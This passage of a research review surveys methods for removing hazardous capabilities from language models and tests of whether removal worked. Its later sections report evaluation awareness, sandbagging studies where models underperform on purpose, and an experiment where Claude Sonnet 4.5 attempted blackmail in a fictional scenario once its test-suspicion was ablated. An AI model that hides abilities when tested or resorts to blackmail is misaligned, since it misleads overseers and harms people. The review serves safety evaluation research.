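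Lee and colleagues also tried the method on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model, with $\alpha = 0.25$ and no noise, which makes every weight a quarter smaller. The model lost 4.88% on MMLU on average, and some other methods achieved a similar balance between removal and general ability. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's pretraining. This is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that a longer repair would restore the lost general ability without bringing back the removed skill.

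### Comparing the methods

| Method | Labels needed | Compute | Damage to other skills | Largest model tested | Works on an existing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUT, a relative of RMU | Small forget and retain sets | A short fine-tuning run | 1.5 to 3.9 points on MMLU, more in neighbouring subjects | 34 billion | Yes |
| Document filtering | Every document | One training run per variant | Loses harmless text in flagged documents | 6.9 billion, by O'Brien and colleagues | No |
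| Token filtering | Every token, from a classifier | One training run per variant | Slight loss in biology | 1.8 billion | No |
| Selective masking | Part of the data, with some errors tolerable | About 5% extra to match general knowledge | 38% of compute in related subjects | 254 million | No |
| GRAM | Part of the data, though full labels work better | One training run for all variants | Small | 5 billion | No |
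| Unlearning, then distillation | Small forget and retain sets | Up to 60–80% of retraining | 4.88% on MMLU | 2 billion | Yes |

The damage figures come from different tests, so they are only a rough guide. The model sizes come from published experiments that measured removal, but developers already filter training data for larger models, such as gpt-oss.

Someone who has only a finished model can choose between the methods in the first and last rows. Unlearning alone is cheap enough for most researchers, and it may be adequate if users can reach the model only through a company's service and can't train it further. Distillation makes more sense for a company that already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one, because unlearning first adds little to the cost. For a developer about to start pretraining, the choice depends mostly on how well the hazardous text can be labelled. Filtering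 is simpler if a classifier can find nearly all of it, while routing becomes more attractive if the classifier will miss a lot or if different customers need different skills.

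## Checking whether a removed capability is gone

Suppose a developer applies one of these methods and the model's score on a hazardous biology test falls from 65% to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The knowledge may be absent, so that the model would have to relearn it from scratch. It may be suppressed, meaning the weights still store it but the treatment stops the model from using it. Or the model may still be able to use the knowledge but did not show it on this test, perhaps because it handles the question format badly or deliberately underperformed. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds an intermediate state, in which the treatment has weakened the knowledge without eliminating it.

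Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of absence. It applies to facts nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If a developer has removed this fact, the weights should contain no clue to the right year. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the original weights, $U$ for the unlearning method and $Y$ for the answer,

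$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Researchers can't calculate this directly for a real model, so they run a series of tests. The early ones are cheap, but a suppressed model can easily pass them.

### Test scores and the right baseline

Chance is a poor baseline for WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on unfiltered text and others on text without the documents that a filter had flagged as hazardous biology, so those models had hardly seen the hazardous material. The table shows the models' accuracy in percent.

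| Model | All WMDP biology questions | Questions with shortcuts | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strict filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Looser filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

The filtered models scored about 40% on the full test, where guessing would give 25%, partly because the options give away some answers. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%. Three other models scored 50–55% when they were given the options without the question, and all three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. These 405 are the questions with shortcuts in the table.

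A harder version of the test doesn't present the options together. Researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and count the most probable one as its choice. The filtered models scored at chance. O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the filtered models had just had less practice with multiple-choice questions. They trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 99,000 additional multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about two points, so lack of practice doesn't explain the gap.

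A treated model should therefore score about the same as a model that never learned the material, and a lower score isn't necessarily better. O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its activations on hazardous text. On the multiple-choice questions without shortcuts, it produced lower scores than filtering did, but its effect was much easier to undo. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) makes the general point that comparing a treated model with the original measures only how much it changed. To check whether it changed in the right way, researchers need to compare it with models retrained without the forget set. They need several of these, because training runs vary.

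Many test models are so small that they score near chance even without any removal, so researchers often measure prediction error instead. This can also mislead, because a model's average error could be high just from giving a few telltale words almost no probability. To guard against this when testing gradient masking on Wikipedia, Shilov and colleagues fitted a correction to each token's score after training, then looked at the spread of errors over all the biology tokens. Errors had risen moderately across many tokens, which is better evidence of lost knowledge than a few extreme errors would be.

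### What a WMDP score means

Li and colleagues, who created WMDP, infer that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use. This is reasonable for a model that never learned the material, but it fails for one whose knowledge is suppressed. Li and colleagues don't claim that a high-scoring model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine separate facts into the steps needed to make a weapon. WMDP also leaves out abilities that a real project might require, such as interpreting images or using software tools.

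A failed experiment by O'Brien and colleagues suggests that the score partly measures something other than knowledge. They had a language model rewrite hazardous biology papers with false content, then trained filtered models on the result. The models should not have been able to learn correct answers from this text, yet their scores often rose. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the text made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit cues in the questions.

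WMDP isn't unusual in having such flaws. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) audited 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Questions that appear word for word online tended to inflate accuracy, while badly written ones tended to lower it and changed how models ranked. In a removal study, badly written questions could make a model seem to know less than it does.

### Reworded questions and internal probes

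If a model fails only the original questions, the removal method may have affected one question format and left the knowledge usable. *K-Bench* (2026) criticises many unlearning methods for assuming that a set of held-out questions is enough to reveal any remaining knowledge. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) tests each topic with direct, indirect and reversed questions, and counts the worst case. For example, a model might fail to name a book's author but still name the book when given the author. If a model answers 10% of direct questions and 40% of reversed ones, the 25% average understates how much knowledge a user could extract.

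Open-ended answers can help distinguish ignorance from refusal. Rathi and Radford asked 1.8-billion-parameter models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. The models trained with token filtering answered correctly at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Some of their answers were repetitive nonsense, and others were fluent but false, such as one that linked dry lips to cancer and heart disease. A model that still had the knowledge but suppressed it could produce similar errors, but a refusal or scrambled text would be a more obvious sign of suppression.

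Researchers can also look for the knowledge in the model's activations. Li and colleagues found that linear probes couldn't recover what their method had removed. This is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that probes also do badly on models treated with RMU, the method that misdirects activations on hazardous text, even though carefully written prompts can still get hazardous answers from those models. A linear probe can miss information that is in the weights but not in the activations it reads, or that is in those activations in a more complicated form.

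*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) uses a stronger probe. For each layer, researchers train a small decoder on part of the forget set to produce the forgotten text from the activations, then test it on the rest. On three standard unlearning benchmarks, including WMDP, they found that current methods mostly leave the information in the activations and make the model's output stage insensitive to it. The decoder could also learn about the subject from its training examples, so researchers need to compare its score with that of the same decoder on a model that never learned the material.

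A positive probe result is evidence that a model has knowledge of a subject only if the probe recovers answers about that subject. Detecting that a text is about the subject isn't enough, because Rathi and Radford's filtered models could distinguish medical from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model, although they had very little medical knowledge.

### The relearning curve

In a relearning test, researchers train the model further on text about the removed subject and measure its prediction error at intervals. Plotting this error against the amount of training text gives a relearning curve. The curve starts at the error an ordinary test would measure, and its shape shows how quickly the model relearns the subject, which an ordinary test can't measure.

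Suppose an unfiltered model has an error of 2.5 on medical text, while a model treated to remove medical knowledge and one trained without medical text both have an error of 3.5. After the last two are trained on a million tokens of medical text, the treated model's error falls to 2.6 and the other's to 3.3. The treated model improved much faster, so the treatment probably left much of its medical knowledge intact.

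Researchers usually summarise the curve by the number of tokens a model needs to match the unfiltered model. If the treated model needs 2 million, that alone doesn't show whether it still had the knowledge, because a model without the knowledge can also learn a lot from 2 million tokens. Deeb and Roger identify this lack of a baseline as the main problem with earlier relearning tests. A model trained without the material provides one. The treated model's 2 million is strong evidence that the knowledge was suppressed if the baseline model needs 20 million, but no evidence of this if the baseline model also needs 2 million.

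Comparing how much accuracy two treated models regain during retraining can mislead if they start from different scores. For example, if one model rises from 25% to 60% and another from 40% to 65%, the second gains less but ends with the higher score. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares methods at points where the treated models have nearly the same accuracy on the forget set before retraining.

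### Testing on facts the retraining didn't teach

Deeb and Roger avoided the need for a baseline in 2024 by testing models on facts that the retraining couldn't have taught them. They took facts that the model had learned in pretraining, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century, and divided them into five groups. Knowing the facts in one group was little help in guessing those in another. They unlearned all five groups, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. The main measure is

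$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

They tried three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, including RMU and gradient ascent. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. They also tested a version of Zephyr-7B that RMU's creators had treated and released, and recovered most of its lost accuracy on WMDP questions.

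The 88% recovery rate overstates the share of facts that survived, because the questions had four options and a model can guess. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored 61.6%. A model that had lost everything would still score about 25%, for a recovery rate of 36%. Subtracting chance from both scores would lower the 88% to 81%, which is still high for knowledge that the methods were supposed to remove.

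Deeb and Roger checked that the test could detect hidden knowledge by trying it on a model that was certain to have some. They taught the model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, which left the information in the first half untouched. Unlearning lowered the model's accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining it on some of the birthdays raised its accuracy on the others to 83%. A model that had never learned any of the birthdays reached only 31% after the same retraining.

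In their main experiments, invented birthdays were easier to remove than facts from pretraining, and two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. Studies that teach a model facts by fine-tuning and then remove them may therefore make a method look more effective than it is. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which covers models that process both images and text, also finds that pretrained knowledge fades more slowly than fine-tuned knowledge. It gives a mathematical reason for the difference. Restoring the weights from before fine-tuning would erase the added facts without affecting anything else, but there is no equivalent way to remove pretrained knowledge.

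Deeb and Roger's test can still miss hidden knowledge, for instance if a method hides each fact in a different part of the model. It is also hard to apply to skills such as coding, because practice on some problems helps with others.

### Results from models that never learned the material

Three studies compared RMU with filtering by measuring how much text on the removed subject each model needed to match an unfiltered model's prediction error. The table gives these amounts as multiples of what the RMU model needed in the same study.

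| Study | Model size | RMU | Document filtering | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | 1 | 1.5 | Loss masking 3, token removal 13 |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | 1 | 6.5 to 7 | Gradient masking 7 |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | 1, on a filtered model | 0.7 | Token filtering 1.5, suppression during pretraining 14 |

In Rathi and Radford's study, the RMU model started with a much higher error on medical text than the filtered models, so RMU would have looked like the most thorough method in a test before retraining. But the model's error fell steeply almost as soon as retraining began. Larger models needed less retraining relative to their pretraining compute with every method, and the amount fell fastest with RMU.

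A filtered model is an imperfect stand-in for one that never learned the material, as the small advantage of document filtering in that study shows. Rathi and Radford's document filter left enough medical text for the model to learn a fair amount of medicine, so it had less to relearn. Token removal left much less medical text and is probably the better baseline.

Shilov and colleagues' RMU model took 13 million tokens of biology text to retrain, compared with 85 million for the weaker of two document filters and 92 million for both the stricter filter and gradient masking. Some of the masked model's resistance to retraining may have come from general damage, since a weaker model may learn everything more slowly. To check, they retrained filtered models from earlier points in training, when those models were as weak at general text as the masked one. The curves for the masked and weakly filtered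 models converged late in retraining, so masking's small advantage over the weak filter may not reflect better removal.

O'Brien and colleagues ran the longest test, with up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of text similar to what the filter had removed. They report that filtering resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as circuit breaking and other safeguards applied after training, but concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training text, because someone who can run 100 steps could probably run thousands more.

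Their most revealing comparison used ordinary Wikipedia text. Training on it quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't improve the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. Since the text taught the filtered models nothing relevant, the knowledge that returned in the circuit-broken models must already have been in their weights. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) likewise holds that harmless training ideally brings nothing back in a model retrained without the material, but tends to bring knowledge back in an unlearned one. Harmless training is therefore a useful test for suppression, but passing it doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* reports that its own unlearning method passes, but the knowledge might still return after training on text closer to what was removed.

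### Slow relearning without absence

A model can also relearn slowly for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data, then used some of them once every 50 pretraining steps to change the weights so that the model predicted medical text worse. At 1 billion parameters, this model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model, while a model trained on the same filtered data without this step needed 0.10 million.

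That is about 20 times as much, so lack of exposure to medicine can't be the whole explanation. The extra training must have left the model in a state that makes medicine harder to learn. This could be useful to a developer, but it means that slow relearning alone doesn't show that a capability is gone. The advantage was smaller on medical questions than on medical text. After a longer round of retraining, the model did about as well on the questions as one trained with token filtering.

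RMU looks better in this study than in the other two because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model they had already filtered. The absolute token counts also aren't comparable between studies. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens, while Shilov and colleagues' much smaller filtered models needed at least 85 million. The two teams used different text and different filters, and a model may be able to match an unfiltered model's error on medical papers partly by learning how those papers are written.

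### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

A removal method can pass all these tests by ruining the model, so researchers also have to measure which other abilities the model keeps. An average over many subjects can hide serious damage. MMLU, the standard test of general knowledge, covers 57 subjects. If a model lost 20 points in two biology subjects and nothing elsewhere, its average over the subjects would fall by only 0.7 points.

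O'Brien and colleagues therefore report high-school and college biology separately from the 53 subjects outside biology. They leave virology out of both groups because it overlaps so much with WMDP. The exclusion is understandable, but it means neither score measures whether the model can still help with harmless virology, where damage is most likely.

Glarou and Jaggi measured how much each method raised the prediction error on correct answers at 1 billion parameters.

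| Method | Medicine (target) | Biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| RMU on a filtered model | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 |
| Suppression during pretraining | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

All four methods harmed knowledge of biology much more than general knowledge. Suppression during pretraining was the most selective, since it harmed biology about half as much as RMU did for nearly the same loss of medical knowledge. But in the smallest models, with 113 million parameters, suppression harmed biology slightly more than RMU did.

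Attackers and defenders in computer security often use the same knowledge, and Li and colleagues accept that removing it may hurt both equally. They suggest giving ordinary users the treated model and approved professionals the original. Filtering could also affect subjects that nobody thought to test, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an unanswered question.

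### What a model can do without the knowledge

A model that lacks the knowledge can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. In the closed-book version, the model saw only the question, and in the open-book version it also saw the abstract containing the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book version. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the abstract, but every defence failed when the researchers trained the models further and also gave them the abstract.

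If a search engine can find the text, a person could read it without the model, so O'Brien and colleagues expect the model to add little. That seems too optimistic for long technical documents, which a model might explain or combine better than a novice could. A closed-book score is also weak evidence of what a model can do with a search tool.

A model may also work out a removed fact from what it still knows. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by considering only facts that nobody could guess, but much scientific knowledge follows from other knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites evidence that language models can infer general knowledge from scattered information in their training data, and raises the question of whether dangerous skills could arise this way from text that a filter has approved. Nobody has settled this for frontier models, which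 reason much better than the models in these studies. Rathi and Radford also suggest that filtering may become less effective in the most capable models, which might need only a few missed examples to learn what was filtered out.

Filtering also seems better suited to removing a body of facts than a tendency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it appears more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data with toxic text filtered out, and found that they didn't consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that a model needs precise information to explain a laboratory technique, but not to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request.

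### Is suppression enough behind an interface?

Relearning tests are clearly relevant to models with published weights, which anyone can retrain. Researchers disagree about whether a company that serves a model only through an interface needs to meet the same standard. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly for this setting, where the company can apply it before users reach the model and again after a customer fine-tunes it. If users can't change the weights, how quickly the model would relearn doesn't affect them directly. Deeb and Roger concede that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach, not removing it.

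They still prefer removal as a goal, because it is difficult to show that information is hard enough to reach. RMU withstood many automated attacks, but people writing prompts by hand then got around it. Testers can try only a sample of possible prompts, so a more skilful user may obtain information that they could not. O'Brien and colleagues argue that resistance to retraining is useful evidence even for closed models, because a model that doesn't relearn quickly probably has nothing for a clever prompt to bring out. The results from suppression during pretraining weaken this argument, since a model can relearn slowly for other reasons, but rapid relearning is still a good warning sign that the capability remains.

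Suppression is also less safe if customers can fine-tune the model through the interface. Since training on Wikipedia undid circuit breaking, a customer with a harmless purpose might accidentally restore hazardous knowledge. A company that offers fine-tuning would need to repeat its tests on each fine-tuned version or suppress the knowledge again.

Filtering also has drawbacks for a company that wants to serve legitimate experts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could give trusted users a filtered model and a database of the missing material. The model's ability to use supplied text would then be an advantage. Rathi and Radford propose keeping a fully capable version for such users, and found that a developer could train the missing material back in without repeating all of pretraining. They also argue that a filtered model would have to reason at greater length about an unfamiliar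 subject, which would give the company's monitoring systems more text in which to detect misuse.

If users cannot fine-tune a model, suppressing a capability may be adequate, provided the company also monitors use and can withdraw or repair the model when someone finds a way around the suppression. This supports a claim about the service as it currently operates. Claiming that the model itself lacks the capability requires a relearning test that compares it with a model that never learned the material. Whether the capability is really gone would matter a great deal if the company later published the weights or had them stolen.

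## When the model studied is smaller than the target, or recognises the test

The relearning tests used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the largest open model in the planning studies had 70 billion. Mistral (2026) reports 1.05 trillion parameters for Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model, about 130 times as many as the largest model in the relearning tests.

Mistral Large 4 has more total parameters than the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but fewer active ones. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, so only 52 billion of its trillion parameters are active at a time. The total is probably more relevant to capability removal, because any of the parameters could store the knowledge. The active count may be a better guide for planning, because it reflects how much computation the model does on each token.

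Hanna and Ameisen found more planning in larger models, and Rathi and Radford found that larger models relearn removed capabilities more easily. If these trends continue, tests on small models will underestimate how much larger models plan and overestimate how well removal lasts in them.

### Testing an extrapolation

Researchers can test a trend by predicting a result before they measure it. They study several sizes of one model family, choose the shape of the curve, and write down a prediction, with an interval, for the largest size.

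Suppose a team measures how often patching redirects a rhyme in five models, each twice the size of the last, from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The rates are 20%, 26%, 29%, 36% and 39%. A straight line through them rises by 4.8 points per doubling and predicts 44.4% at 16 billion. The 95% prediction interval is

$$\hat{y} \pm t_{0.025,\,n-2}\; s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}}$$

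where $x$ counts doublings from the smallest model, $n$ is the number of models, and $s$ measures how far the points scatter around the line. With $n = 5$, $s = 1.10$ and $t = 3.18$, the interval is roughly 39% to 49%. If the 16-billion model scores 43%, the trend has passed one test. If it scores 30%, the team knows not to rely on the line.

Six more doublings lead to about a trillion parameters, where the formula gives 73%, plus or minus 11 points. That interval assumes the line stays straight over the whole range, which one successful prediction can't establish. The line must eventually bend, because a rate can't exceed 100%.

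### A trend that broke down

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, follows a power law in model size. They built a direction from 203 pairs of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other ordinary use, and checked how well it separated 400 other prompts of the two kinds. They measured this by how far the AUROC was from 0.5, the score for guessing.

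The paper describes 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, but names only ten from those families. Only Gemma-3 had more than two sizes, and the only model above 27 billion parameters was a Llama. The main analysis leaves out Qwen because its results did not fit the trend, and the paper cites reports that Qwen models had seen some benchmarks in training. The Qwen results are in an appendix, but excluding a family that doesn't follow a trend makes the trend look more general than it is.

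In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) applied much the same method to more model sizes per family and also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test.

| Model | AUROC of best probe | Relative depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49.2 |
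| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 47.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 61.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 58.8 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61.0 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 50.7 |

The Qwen scores rise, fall and partly recover, while the Gemma scores fall steadily. A power law fitted to the three smallest Qwen models would have predicted an AUROC of 0.86 at 7B and 0.98 at 32B, but the measured values were 0.69 and 0.73. With only three points, the interval around the 7B prediction runs from 0.54 to the maximum of 1, so calculating it would have given some warning that the fit predicts almost nothing.

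Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the Qwen results. When Manek gave the models the first 60% of a test question, their continuations bore little resemblance to the real ones, and Qwen did no better than the other families.

The probes may not have measured recognition of a test at all. In the 14B model, the probe did best on the first of 48 layers. Manek probed the input to each layer, so this probe appears to have used individual token vectors before attention had combined them. At that point a probe can distinguish two sets of prompts by their vocabulary but by little else. Manek suggests that larger models represent the context more abstractly and earlier, but doesn't claim to have shown this. Repeating the analysis with random weights would show how much of the score comes from vocabulary.

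Both studies also report the score from the best layer of each model. Larger models usually have more layers, so they have more chances to score high by luck. This alone could make scores rise slightly with model size. Choosing the layer on one half of the prompts and scoring it on the other would fix the problem.

### Why one family isn't enough

Models in one family usually share an architecture, a developer and much of their training, so a property found in only one family may come from any of these. For instance, the newline controlled the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B but not in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. Size alone therefore can't explain the difference, and the Gemma result is no basis for predicting what another company's larger model will do.

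Pooling results from different model families can create a false trend. Suppose one family has only small models, which all score 0.6, and another has only large ones, which all score 0.8. A plot of both shows scores rising with size, although size makes no difference within either family. Researchers need to test several sizes in each of several families to separate the effect of size from the effect of family.

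There is better evidence that small models can predict the effects of training data. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of various sizes on ten different collections of text and measured their prediction error on six tests. Collections that gave a 57-million-parameter model a lower error generally did the same for a 760-million-parameter model, which used 175 times as much compute. This held even on some tests where the small model did no better than guessing. The smallest models, with 40 million parameters, predicted larger models' results poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two tests of factual questions.

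This is encouraging for removal by filtering, since it suggests that developers can compare filters on small models with little compute. But a correlation shows only that the collections rank similarly at both sizes. Tests on a small model could identify the better of two filters while both leave a large model with a dangerous skill. The weak results on factual questions are also concerning, because hazardous knowledge consists largely of facts. And the largest language model in the study had less than a thousandth of Mistral Large 4's total parameters.

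### Measuring recognition that a model doesn't mention

Studying the largest models avoids extrapolating from smaller ones, but the largest models may recognise the experiment. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its score is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Researchers can count how often a model mentions this suspicion, but a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

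Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to look for unspoken suspicion of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A judge model flagged the transcript if it found a reference to a test in any description. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they graded by hand.

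The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The rate was below 1% for real conversations on claude.ai from users who had allowed training on their data.

The researchers estimated noise from a second sample of real use, in which the method flagged 2 of 50 internal coding transcripts. Both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%, so an evaluation with a flag rate just above 5% isn't clearly different from ordinary coding work. A single reading is also enough to flag a transcript, so small error rates add up. If the NLA and judge wrongly reported a test in one reading out of a thousand,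 they would flag about 5% of transcripts with 50 readings each ($1 - 0.999^{50}$).

Nobody can observe what the model believes, so there is no correct answer to compare these rates with. Instead, the researchers checked whether the rates moved as expected in three situations:

- They compared evaluations with real use, as described above.
- They steered the model with the difference between its activations on a prompt that said it was undergoing testing and on a matched prompt that didn't. Steering towards testing raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it.
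- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. A chemistry exam question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The rate stayed the same or fell on all eleven, though several of the changes were within the noise.

The rewriting test is the most convincing because it keeps the task the same and changes only how artificial it looks. The steering test is partly circular, since adding a "testing" direction to the activations could make the NLA write about tests even if the model's own assessment had not changed.

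The method can also miss suspicion. In the blackmail scenario with the fictional company emails, Opus mentioned a test more often than the NLA detected suspicion of one. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long, and even the tokens next to the model's remarks gave no sign of suspicion. The researchers therefore recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions. A rate of 26% doesn't mean the model thinks there is a 26% chance of a test.

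Asking the model afterwards whether it was in a test would take far fewer resources. But the question could prompt it to notice clues it had missed while responding, and a deceptive model might lie.

The Jacobian lens gives broadly similar results. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a simple score based on how strongly an activation points towards "fictional" and "simulation", compared with a hundred unrelated words. At the start of Opus 4.6's turns, a position that the NLA method had flagged scored higher than an unflagged one 85% of the time. The lens score also passed the steering test on all six evaluations and fell on all eleven sets of rewritten prompts, with statistically significant drops on eight. This agreement matters because the lens doesn't rely on a language model to write its readings, so it can't confabulate as an NLA can.

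### What happens when researchers remove the recognition

Those measurements don't show whether the suspicion affects behaviour. To test this, the same researchers ablated the suspicion in Claude Sonnet 4.5 during the blackmail scenario. They removed the lens directions for 28 words and fragments, including "fake", "scenario" and "benchmark", at every position in the layers where the lens gives readable results. They then repeated the 180 runs across six versions of the scenario.

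The share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from none to 13, or 7% of runs. In most of the other runs, the model still refused and gave ethical reasons. So its good behaviour didn't depend entirely on suspecting a test, but the unaltered model's perfect score made it look safer than it was.

The size of the effect is uncertain, since the 180 runs share only six prompts. Removing "fake" and "fictional" could also weaken the model's ability to doubt anything it reads, including claims it should doubt in real use. Ablating 28 unrelated words would show how much of the change comes from general disruption.

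### Effects on the four kinds of study

Tests of interpretability tools can go wrong if the model recognises a test in the same cases where it shows the property being studied. For example, if the examples of deception come from invented scenarios and the honest examples don't, a probe may learn to detect those scenarios and miss deception in real use. Planning studies are probably less vulnerable, since a model is unlikely to rhyme differently in a test.

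In a sandwiching experiment, the score could be too high if the model recognises the test. Questions from public benchmarks are easy to recognise, and a model may answer more honestly when it suspects a test. Suppose evaluators who use the model's help are right 80% of the time when it recognises the test and 70% when it doesn't. If it recognises half the questions, they score 75%. If unaided evaluators score 55% and experts score 90%, the gap recovered is 0.57. In ordinary use, where the model rarely suspects a test, it would be about 0.43.

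Researchers can check whether recognising a test affects a model's score by giving the model each question in both its original form and a more realistic one, with different evaluators seeing each version. This is better than comparing the questions the model recognised with those it didn't, because those two groups may differ in difficulty. The method needs no access to the model's internals. If the scores match, recognition probably had little effect, provided the rewriting made the test harder to recognise.

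A removal score can mislead for the same reason. A model that recognises a test of hazardous knowledge might give wrong answers on purpose, and its low score would look like successful removal. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025) found that tests of outputs and simple tests of internals could not consistently distinguish deliberate underperformance from real inability, according to the summary in FAR.AI's *All Publications*. Further training restored the hidden abilities, but it also improved models that had not been underperforming on purpose, so a gain after training does not prove that a model was hiding an ability.

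Comparing the treated model with one that never learned the material, as in the relearning tests, reduces this risk. The comparison still can't show whether the treatment suppressed the knowledge or the model chose not to use it, but in either case the developer shouldn't claim that the knowledge is gone.
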